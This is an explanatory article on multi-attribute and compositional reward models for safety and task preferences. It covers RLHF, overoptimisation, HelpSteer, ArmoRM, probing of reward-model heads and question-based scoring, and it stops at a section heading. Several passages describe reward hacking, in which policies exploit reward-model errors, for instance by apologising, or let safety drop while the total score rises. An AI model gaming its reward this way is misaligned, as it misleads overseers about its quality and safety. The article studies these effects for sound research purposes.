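# Multi-Attribute and Compositional Reward Models for Safety and Task Preferences

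## Preferences, reward models and what it means to split a reward into parts

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's movement, to predict how much people would like it. Developers use the scores to train a policy, a second system that chooses actions or responses. Most reward models output a single number. A compositional or multi-attribute reward model outputs a score for each component of the reward, such as helpfulness, correctness and safety, and a further step combines them. An engineer could then inspect the safety score on its own, raise its weight, or reuse it in another system without collecting the preference data again. How well this works depends on what can be learned about the components from preference data, and on what happens to a component once a policy is trained against it.

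### From comparisons to a trained policy

Many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Nobody has a formula for tact, for example, but most people can pick the more tactful of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) did this for Atari games and simulated robots with three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and marks one as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. In the third, a neural network fits a reward function to all the choices so far, and the policy trains on the updated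 function. The experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The fitting step needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

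which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. For each recorded comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and training adjusts the network to make the total loss small. Because people sometimes slip, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, however large the gap.

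The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. This doesn't matter for ranking responses, but it is a problem when using the score to judge whether a response is safe enough, because comparisons alone don't set a zero point.

For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a pipeline of three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can verify. In the last step of the RLHF pipeline the policy does not simply maximise the score. The usual objective,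 in the form that Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give it, is

average reward − λ · KL(policy, starting policy)

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from where it began, and λ sets the price of moving.

### What a comparison leaves undetermined

Suppose response A scores 2 for help and 0 for safety, and response B scores 1 for each. With a weight of 1 on each score, both total 2, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people pick A half the time. If the weight on safety doubles, A still totals 2 but B rises to 3, so the predicted share who pick A falls to about 27%.

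Training runs this calculation in reverse, from choices to scores, and more than one answer can fit the same choices, so we can't tell from the comparison which component decided it. A 27% share for A fits a safety weight of 2, but it fits equally well if the weights are equal and B scores 2 for safety instead of 1. It also fits if raters ignore safety and find B one point more helpful than A.

More comparisons narrow the possible ways to split the reward if they vary enough, but never to a single one, because doubling every safety score and halving the safety weight leaves all predictions unchanged. If the helpful responses in the data are nearly always the safe ones too, even a very large dataset gives little basis for separating helpfulness from safety. A component trained on such data is likely to show entanglement, in which its score also changes with qualities it is not meant to measure.

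When many people supply the choices, a 50% share for A may mean that every rater is indifferent, or that half of them care mostly about help and the other half about safety. An ordinary reward model fits the average opinion in both cases. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a subjective question on which people split 51 to 49. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of its users unhappy.

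### The weighted sum

The standard way to write a reward in parts is

r(x, y) = w₁·c₁(x, y) + w₂·c₂(x, y) + … + wₖ·cₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt or situation, y is the response or action, each c is the score of one component, and each w is a weight that sets how much that component counts. In a neural network, the components often share most of the computation, and each has its own small output layer, or head. An attribute is a named component that people can rate, such as correctness. Barreto and colleagues use the same sum with unnamed components and give each user a separate list of weights.

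In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) work mainly with simulated robots and divide the reward differently, into a component that varies from user to user and a safety component that all users share. The safety component is zero for permitted actions and a large penalty, −K, for unsafe ones. It is the component worth reusing if every user forbids the same behaviour.

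When scores are added together, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of danger, unless the penalty is too large for any realistic gain to offset. With weights of 1 for help and 2 for safety, a response that scores 6 for help and 0 for safety totals 6 and beats B, which totals 3. Some methods therefore score harm with a separate cost model instead of including it in the sum, and require the policy to keep that cost within a limit, however much task reward it would gain by exceeding it.

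### Overoptimisation

A reward model approximates what people want from limited data, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce responses that the model scores wrongly. This is called overoptimisation. The learned score keeps rising while the quality people wanted stops improving or gets worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a language reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can gain reward by apologising, even if its answers don't improve.

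Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. The team then optimised against each proxy and watched the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

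R = d(α − βd)

with α and β fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In this set-up the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

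How far a policy can safely move also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound under which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, moving further risks overoptimisation without further gain. The gain also grows slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the formula fitted closely, but plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact curve. Neither study used human judgements as its ground truth, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their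 law by training a policy.

An imperfect score does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. In the simplest case, described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy is off by a constant, so it still ranks every output correctly and selecting on it does no harm. Random error is also fairly harmless. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, the true reward rises half as much as the proxy.

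Optimising a reward lowers the true acceptance rate only if the reward's errors correlate with the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this with a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature that raters' choices happened to favour. Under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data, the feature can stop correlating with acceptability. Optimisation can then lower the true acceptance rate even though the reward predicted well in training.

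When a reward has several components, overall success is a poor indicator of whether one of them is failing. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robot policies trained on a visual reward, reports that task success rose while a specific semantic failure grew, with both measured from the simulator's state rather than the reward. Similarly, a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety can improve because helpfulness rises, even as safety falls. Separate scores would show the drop in safety as long as the safety score stays accurate. But that score is also a learned proxy, and the policy is optimized against it, including its errors.

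### An accurate score and a safe policy

Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, which is the share of cases in a fixed set of examples where it scores the better response higher. Accuracy does not measure whether a policy trained with the reward model behaves safely. The only way to measure that is to train the policy and observe what it does.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the general quality of the language model responses it selects and the policies it trains. The benchmark measures how often a reward model picks the one correct response out of four, and it reports safety separately. The highest-ranked model scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions, a gap that a single average would hide. Across 113 reward models, the average benchmark score correlated strongly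 (0.87) with performance in best-of-16 sampling. It predicted reinforcement learning results less well. Among the 17 reward models tested there, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply, even for some of the top scorers, when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. The best-of-16 tests covered mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following but not safety, so the 0.87 correlation is not evidence that a good safety score yields a safe policy.

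Razin and colleagues explain part of this. A reward model can rank all the likely responses correctly and still give them nearly identical scores, in which case training barely changes the policy. They prove that a given improvement takes longer as this spread in scores, the reward variance, shrinks. A policy can even improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an almost entirely inaccurate one. Their proof of this last result covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible output, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results. The spread also depends on the policy, so a safety head that works well for training one language model may have little effect on another.

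Lin and Brown trained a reward model for simulated robots on mixed preferences, and it correctly scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones. But the score also reflected the majority's task preferences. When Lin and Brown added it to the reward for a new task, the outcome was highly sensitive to the relative weight of the two, and performance suffered when one group of users had supplied most of the data.

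### Four kinds of transfer

Transfer means using a component, without retraining it, on users, tasks, rules or inputs that its training did not include. Papers use the word for quite different achievements. A safety component might, for example, penalise a simulated car for driving too close to others.

A new passenger who cares more about speed than comfort needs different weights but the same components, which makes this a case of transfer to new users or weights. Barreto and colleagues distinguish predicting new choices by people who rated the training data from the harder task of predicting choices by people who rated none of it. In their language-model experiments, they froze the components, fitted new weights from as few as 30 comparisons, and adapted well to unseen users. However, those users were synthetic, defined by likes and dislikes for text features such as length and the number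 of adverbs, so the experiments tested adaptation to taste and did not test safety.

An example of transfer to a new task is asking the car to park when it has only practised overtaking. The rule about distance stays the same, but the distance component may still reward some of the old task's goals, as in Lin and Brown's mixed score.

If the authorities double the minimum distance, the safety rule itself changes. A component that reproduces the old rule perfectly now gives wrong answers, and its success at parking was no evidence that it could handle the change. The component needs some way to take in the new rule, for instance as part of its input.

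Finally, transfer may be to new inputs or policies, while the passenger, the task and the rule stay the same. For example, fog may cover the camera, or the policy may produce a manoeuvre that appears nowhere in the training data. For a language model, the new input might be an unfamiliar phrasing or a deliberate attack. Training itself causes some of this shift, because a policy that improves also produces behaviour that the reward model was not trained on. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training, which they found kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A frozen component lacks this protection. A new task also usually brings new inputs, so when a reused safety score fails on a new task, a further experiment is needed to tell whether the task or the inputs caused the failure.

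## Separate scores trained on ratings of named attributes

Comparisons between responses don't determine how a reward divides into parts. The most direct remedy is to have people rate each response on named attributes, such as correctness and coherence, and train a network to predict every rating. This fixes the scale of each component, since a response that raters gave a 3 for correctness should get a correctness score close to 3. Ratings don't guarantee that the components are distinct, though. Raters may give nearly the same ratings for two attributes, and the network's score for an attribute may measure something that only resembles it.

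### One head per attribute

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, asked people to mark responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then trained a large language model to predict the marks. The model processes the prompt followed by the response. Normally its last layer would predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers of reward models remove that layer and keep what feeds into it, a list of several thousand numbers, h(x, y), that summarises the whole text. Each head multiplies these numbers by its own learned coefficients v and adds up the products:

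cⱼ(x, y) = vⱼ · h(x, y)

If aⱼ is the raters' mark for attribute j, the loss for one response is

L = Σⱼ (cⱼ(x, y) − aⱼ)²

Suppose a response is rated 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness, and the heads predict 3 and 2.5. Under squared error, they add 1 and 0.25 to the loss. When similar responses get different ratings, squared error pulls the prediction towards the average, so an even mix of 0s and 4s pulls it towards 2, just as ratings of all 2s would.

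Many datasets rate only some attributes. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Haoxiang Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads, from eight datasets with different rating schemes. They leave missing ratings out of the training loss, so a response with only a safety label adjusts only the safety head. Each head therefore learns only from responses rated for its attribute, and its scores on other kinds of text are extrapolations. For example, if all the safety labels are on conversations about crime and self-harm, the safety head was not trained on any dangerous answers to programming questions.

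Ratings contain information that comparisons lose. If someone records only which response won, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. Ratings also have a fixed reference point, which comparisons lack. HelpSteer2 (Wang et al.) points out that a developer can therefore compare scores across prompts and set one minimum safety score for all of them.

### The ratings and who gave them

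*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) released the first HelpSteer dataset, which has 37,000 responses, each rated by one of about 200 raters in the United States. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 raters, with at least three for each response, and its final dataset has 21,362 responses to 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share. The table gives the average rating for each attribute, the agreement between raters (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and the attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

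| Attribute in HelpSteer2 | Average mark (0–4) | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.94 means that a straight-line fit on the correctness marks accounts for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness marks. This correlation is higher than the agreement between two people who mark the same response for the same attribute. The two figures are different statistics, but they suggest that "helpful" and "correct" differ no more in these data than one rater differs from the next. The data therefore give a network little from which to learn the distinction.

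In the first HelpSteer, the same correlation was 0.85. Wang and colleagues think it rose because stronger models wrote the newer responses. Nearly all of those responses are coherent, so factual errors are the main reason one is less helpful than another. The overlap between two attributes therefore depends on which responses people rate, as well as on how carefully the instructions define the terms. A team that wants separate heads for helpfulness and correctness would have to look for responses that are accurate but useless, or useful despite a mistake.

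Agreement on helpfulness was initially 0.47. It rose partly because the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters, and partly because they kept only the three closest marks out of as many as five and dropped responses on which raters still differed by more than two points. The final dataset excludes about half of all the marks. Filtering by agreement is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it would also remove real disagreement about attributes on which people honestly differ, such as offensiveness.

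None of the five attributes in HelpSteer2 is safety, but a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset scored 92.8% in the safety category of RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. That category mostly tests whether a reward model scores refusing an unsafe request above complying with it. Wang and colleagues had not expected the result and suggest that helpful responses tend to be safe. A reward model can therefore do well on a safety benchmark without having a component for safety.

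UltraFeedback is larger and uses GPT-4 instead of human raters. GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave an overall score. Machine ratings are cheap and consistent, but every head trained on them learns the rater's errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 picks the better response on RewardBench only 86% of the time, well below the best reward models trained on human ratings, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

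For safety, the BeaverTails dataset labels each response as safe or unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF, from the same research group, supplies pairs of responses, which ArmoRM uses to set weights rather than to train a head. Both datasets deliberately include offensive material so that models can learn which responses are safe. A head trained on yes-or-no labels estimates the probability of the label "safe", not the severity of the harm. A rude joke and instructions for making a poison can therefore both score near zero, and a score of 0.5 may belong to a mildly risky response or to one that the model cannot classify.

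Extra heads do not seem to make a reward model more accurate overall. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five attributes and another on helpfulness alone, using the same responses and the same 70-billion-parameter starting model. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and 94.6 in its safety category, compared with 92.4 and 94.0 for the five-attribute model. These gaps are too small to show that the extra attributes do harm, but without evidence that they help accuracy, the case for separate heads has to rest on what a developer can do with the separate scores.

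### ArmoRM

ArmoRM, released in June 2024, is the best-known attempt to show that a reward model can have interpretable parts and still compete on accuracy. Its heads were trained on the following data.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
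| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | overall score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge's score |

Another 2,400 mathematics examples help train UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. Only one of the 19 heads concerns safety, and it learned from about 5% of the rated examples. Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1 but kept similar attributes separate because HelpSteer's human raters and GPT-4 had followed different instructions. ArmoRM therefore has two heads called helpfulness. Keeping them separate was sensible, since each head predicts the ratings of one group of raters using one set of guidelines, and two heads with the same name can measure different things.

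Training took little compute because the team froze an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which others had already trained as an ordinary single-score reward model, and fitted only the heads. Each head is then a separate linear regression that an ordinary processor can solve. Fitting one head can't affect the others, but it also can't add anything to the shared representation. If the original single-score training discarded a distinction that matters for safety, the heads can't recover it.

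Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so any positive mixture of them would favour long answers. ArmoRM corrects each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity head's score:

c′ⱼ = cⱼ − λⱼ · c_verbosity

The team chose each λⱼ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. The correlation may not be zero on other responses. If λ for helpfulness is 0.3, a response that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.5 for verbosity gets a corrected helpfulness score of 0.65. The correction also lowers the scores of answers that need to be long, and it depends on the accuracy of the verbosity head.

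The last piece, the gating network, sets the weights. Its input is the model's internal summary of the prompt alone. Three hidden layers of 1,024 units turn this into 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores. To train the gating network, the team froze everything else and used the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of paired responses. Because scores between 0 and 1 differ by so little, they multiplied the reward by a learned factor that started at 100. At that factor, a lead of 0.02 gives a predicted 88% chance that people prefer the response.

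Weights that depend on the prompt can make safety count more for a question about explosives than for one about fractions. Suppose a simplified model has two heads, with weights that sum to 1. A dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.3 and 1. The refusal wins only if the weight on safety exceeds 0.375. Since the gating network sets that weight from the prompt alone, a harmful request that looks routine may get a weight below this threshold. The dangerous answer then wins even though the safety head scored it correctly.

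The gating network learns whichever weights best predict the choices in its training pairs, without being told how much safety should matter. Where two heads give nearly the same scores, the pairs can't determine how the weight should divide between them, so a developer shouldn't take a split such as "40% correctness, 10% helpfulness" literally. The same applies to weights set by hand. For HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA team gave helpfulness, correctness and coherence fixed weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45 because these best separated the good and bad responses on RewardBench. The first two attributes have a correlation of 0.94, so quite different weights would rank most responses in the same order.

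ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. In the safety category it rose from 87.8 to 92.2. Wang and colleagues report no results for a version without the gating network or the length correction, so the source of the gain is unclear, and part of it may come from the extra training data. They also trained no policy, so their results cover only accuracy on RewardBench. That benchmark has since lost much of its value, because the best models exceeded 95% by 2025 and some categories contain superficial clues to the better answer. The HelpSteer3 paper notes that in the mathematics problems, the better answers put the result in a box and the worse ones don't.

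### Scores that come with a margin of error

An ordinary head's output of 2 doesn't show whether similar responses all received 2 or a mixture of 0s and 4s. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model in which each head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which together describe a bell curve of likely ratings. The team used HelpSteer2's five attributes and tried two ways of training the heads.

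One is maximum likelihood, which adjusts μ and s to make the actual ratings as probable as possible. This favours a wide curve where ratings scatter and a narrow one where they don't. The other draws a random value from the curve and minimises its squared distance from the rating a. Averaged over the random draws, that loss equals

(μ − a)² + s²

The second term is smallest when s is zero, regardless of the ratings, so the loss doesn't train the head to predict how much ratings vary. In effect, the loss adds noise to the scores during training while pushing that noise toward zero.

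When training started from Skywork-Reward, a strong single-score model, plain heads scored 92.0 on RewardBench, heads trained with random draws 92.9, and heads trained by maximum likelihood 91.7. When it started from the single-score model behind ArmoRM, the scores were 88.3, 89.9 and 87.6. Lou and colleagues credit the improvement to modelling preferences as distributions. But the maximum-likelihood heads, whose loss does fit the spread, scored lowest both times, so the improvement may simply have come from the noise in the random draws.

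Lou and colleagues add the attributes' variances to get the total uncertainty, which is correct only if the errors on different attributes are independent. They defend this assumption by arguing that the attributes are disentangled, but they trained on HelpSteer2, where helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.94. Correlated ratings do not prove correlated errors, but a rater who overlooks a mistake will probably rate the response too high on both attributes. If two heads have equal variances and their errors correlate at 0.9, the true variance of the sum is almost twice what the formula gives.

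Disagreement between models may be a better warning sign. The same team trained three copies with different random seeds and measured the largest gap between their scores for a response. A wide gap suggests that the training data didn't determine what the score should be. They report that policies trained only on low-uncertainty scores gave better answers on AlpacaEval, a test of general quality. The same measure could be used with a safety head to send unfamiliar cases to a person. It would miss errors shared by all three copies, which started from the same model and were trained on the same ratings.

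### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The HelpSteer series itself moved away from attribute ratings. HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs of responses. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions judged which response in a pair was better and by how much, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Raters of programming and science questions needed relevant work experience or a degree. Models trained on these comparisons reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, about ten percentage points above the previous best. The dataset was also filtered to remove potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so labels for a safety head must come from elsewhere.

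In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) use attributes as inputs to the reward model rather than outputs. They measure a response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it is a refusal, then feed these four values into a model that outputs one score. Across ten language models trained on the same human comparisons, the ability to tell preferred from rejected responses rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. Raters don't have to label the attributes, and developers can check each input directly. But a toxicity score is sensitive to hostile wording and may miss polite instructions for something dangerous.

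Other work, such as the weighting method ENCORE, keeps the heads but changes how much each one counts. Models that score generated video have widely adopted the multi-head design because a clip can look sharp and still show the wrong thing.

### Testing whether a head matches its name

The easiest way to check for entanglement is to score a large set of responses and compare the correlation between heads with the correlation between people's ratings of the same responses. If the heads' correlation is clearly higher, that is a sign of entanglement. A high correlation alone isn't enough, since even perfect heads for helpfulness and correctness would correlate at about 0.94 on data like HelpSteer2, because the ratings do. The check is most informative on responses where the attributes differ, such as polite refusals of harmless requests, which are safe but unhelpful.

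A more direct test uses edited pairs, in which a tester changes a single property of a response, for instance by replacing a correct date with a wrong one while keeping the length and tone. The correctness score should fall, and the coherence and verbosity scores should not change. A safety head should be tested both with edits that remove a necessary warning, which should lower its score, and with edits that replace an alarming word with a neutral synonym, which should not. Changing only one property is difficult. An answer with a wrong date is also less helpful, so the tester has to decide beforehand which scores may change and by how much.

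In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) includes small probes of this type in a software library for examining reward models, and applies them to ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward. Lengthening a response hardly affected ArmoRM's score, as expected given its length correction. A confident tone and heavier formatting raised ArmoRM's score and lowered Skywork's. With only one to three pairs per property, these results can only suggest what to investigate further. They also cover only overall scores, so they do not show which of ArmoRM's heads responded to the tone.

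### Looking inside the network

A head could pass both kinds of test on familiar text and still depend on the same internal signals as other heads. If so, their scores might move together on unfamiliar text. Researchers examine this through attribution, which calculates how much each part of the network contributes to a score. ArmoRM and Skywork each have 32 layers of two blocks, or 64 blocks. Each block adds its output to a running total, and the head calculates the score from the final total. Because the head only multiplies and adds, the score is almost exactly the sum of one contribution from each block.

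Nadaf ran it on four groups of RewardBench pairs, with 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. For each group he listed the ten blocks that contributed most. He then compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of blocks two lists share by the number of distinct blocks across both. In Skywork the overlap between groups ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, so any two lists shared at least nine of their ten blocks. In ArmoRM it ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared blocks. For example, one block in the thirteenth layer was among the top ten for 139 of the 200 safety pairs but was not among the three most frequent for helpfulness or correctness.

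Nadaf interprets the difference as a sign of ArmoRM's multi-attribute design, but there are two reasons for caution. First, his library represents ArmoRM by the average of its 19 heads by default, and the comparison is between groups of test pairs, so it doesn't establish that the safety head relies on different blocks from the helpfulness head. Second, ArmoRM's developers froze a single-score model and trained only the heads and the gating network on top. All 64 blocks are therefore unchanged from single-score training, and training on attributes cannot have made them specialise. The contrast with Skywork may come from the different base models and training data, or from the direction in which the heads read the final total. Running the same analysis on ArmoRM's parent model with its original head would help to separate these explanations.

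Attribution also describes how much each block adds to a score, which can differ from how the score would change if the block behaved differently. Activation patching tests the effect of such a change. The researcher runs the model on the better response, replaces one block's output with its output for the worse response, and measures how much the score changes. On a helpfulness pair, Skywork's final feed-forward block had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's feed-forward block moved the score by 30 points. Across all 64 blocks, the average rank correlation between attribution and the effect of patching was −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

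Nadaf's main finding is this failure, and he warns against using attribution to support causal claims. His warning also applies to the overlap figures, which come from attribution. His patching tests used one pair per attribute in each model, so the individual numbers are rough. A stronger test of a safety head would patch each block in turn and record all 19 scores. If patching some blocks changed the safety score but left the others nearly unchanged, this would be causal evidence of a separate safety component. The experiment is feasible because the library gives access to each head's direction.

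### Bad labels in a single attribute

These tests all check whether a head is distinct and responds to the right things. A head can also score badly because it has learned to reproduce bad ratings, which the usual ways of cleaning data may miss. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026) studied this problem in a model with five heads that score generated video for visual quality, consistency over time, amount of motion, match to the text prompt and factual consistency.

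Wang and colleagues measured each training example's self-influence, which is roughly how strongly the example affects the model's parameters during training. Self-influence is high when a label conflicts with everything else the model has learned, but also when a correct label belongs to an unusual example. It is usually computed from the total loss over all attributes. They computed it separately for each head and found that the figures were barely related. Many examples with low total self-influence had very high self-influence on a single head, because four unremarkable labels had diluted the effect of one suspicious label.

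The head that scores how well a video matches its text prompt showed the problem most clearly. Of the 1% of examples with the greatest influence on that head, 84.8% had the lowest possible rating. When people checked these videos again, they found that many fitted their prompts quite well, and they raised the rating of one clip, of a knight riding through fog, from 1 to 4. Before any examples were removed, the model's average correlation with the test ratings was 68.3 (out of 100). Removing the examples with the highest total influence lowered it to 67.8, while removing the worst examples for each head separately raised it to 69.6.

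Text datasets may or may not have labels this uneven, and the gains in video were modest. But other attributes can easily outweigh a safety label in a total over many attributes, so each head is worth checking before relying on a safety score. Correcting labels can also improve one head with little effect on the others. When Wang and colleagues had people re-mark only the 1% of text-match labels with the highest influence and retrained the model, that head's correlation with the test ratings rose from 50.6 to 51.6, and no other head's correlation changed by more than about 0.3.

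## Scores from written questions, rules and rubrics

A head for correctness or safety learns to score its attribute from thousands of ratings. A developer can instead define the attribute in writing, for example by putting the question "Is this reply relevant?" in a prompt. A general-purpose language model, the scoring model, then answers the question for each response with a number or a yes or no. The developer can change the definition by editing a sentence instead of collecting new ratings, although people's choices can still help set the weights.

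### Thirteen questions and a regression

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) splits the reward for a chatbot's replies into 13 attributes, none of which concerns safety. They include helpfulness, factuality, relevance, readability and excessive length. A language model scores each attribute from 1 to 10, using a separate prompt that describes both ends of the scale. For relevance, 1 means off-topic and 10 means very relevant. Faults are scored in reverse, so a 10 for excessive length means the reply is not too long. The number of tokens in the reply is a fourteenth component.

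A scoring model might give almost every reply an 8 or 9 for readability, so the team first rescaled each component to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training data. A logistic regression then found the weights that best predicted which of two replies people chose. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a weighted sum, with only 14 numbers adjusted in training. In one fitted model, the weight on helpfulness was 0.246. If reply A scores one standard deviation higher than reply B on helpfulness and the same on everything else, the formula gives A a 56% chance of being chosen.

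Go and colleagues tried two scoring models, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. For comparison, they built an ordinary reward model by adding a head to Flan-T5-XL and training the whole network on the same choices. The choices came from two helpfulness datasets, one of replies by an AI assistant and one of replies to forum posts.

To test generalisation, the team used two reward models that other developers had trained on larger and more varied data as references. Each reference picked the best of n responses, and the team checked how closely the scores of models trained on 10,000 comparisons followed the reference's score as n grew. The question-based models' scores followed it more closely than the ordinary model's. But the references' training data included the same two datasets, so the test measures agreement with a bigger ordinary reward model on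 new responses and is weak evidence about new tasks.

The overoptimisation test followed Gao and colleagues' design, using the references as gold models and best-of-n sampling against each learned reward model. The first two numeric columns show how consistently the gold score rose with the learned score as n increased, where 1 is perfect. The last two show how often Claude 2, which was not involved in the scoring, preferred the best of 16 responses to a random one of the 16.

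| Reward model | Rank correlation, assistant | Rank correlation, forum | Win rate, assistant | Win rate, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81% | 67% |
| Questions, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74% | 58% |
| Ordinary, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 | 59% | 56% |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, which share a base model. GPT-3.5 is a stronger model, and because of its cost the team optimised against it only up to n = 16, compared with 256 for the others. On the forum data, the difference in win rate between the two Flan-T5-XL models is smaller than the standard errors. The model with fourteen weights has a clearer advantage in resisting overoptimisation, since so few weights leave little room to fit accidents in the training data. However, the test only selected among responses from an unchanged policy, and reinforcement learning could produce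 responses that exploit the scoring model itself.

In a further test on the assistant data, Go and colleagues asked Flan-T5-XL only the helpfulness question and got a win rate of 71%, compared with 75% for six components and 74% for all fourteen, with standard errors of three to four points. The ordinary reward model got 59%, so most of the gain came from asking a language model a question rather than from splitting the reward. The team suggests the ordinary model had too little data to learn from. The additional questions may help slightly, and they also let a developer see why a reply scored badly.

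Most of the scores are correlated, so their individual weights are as hard to interpret as those on HelpSteer2's heads. On the same data and with the same wording, readability's weight changed sign, from +0.18 with GPT-3.5 to −0.12 with Flan-T5-XL.

### Safety rules as yes-or-no propositions

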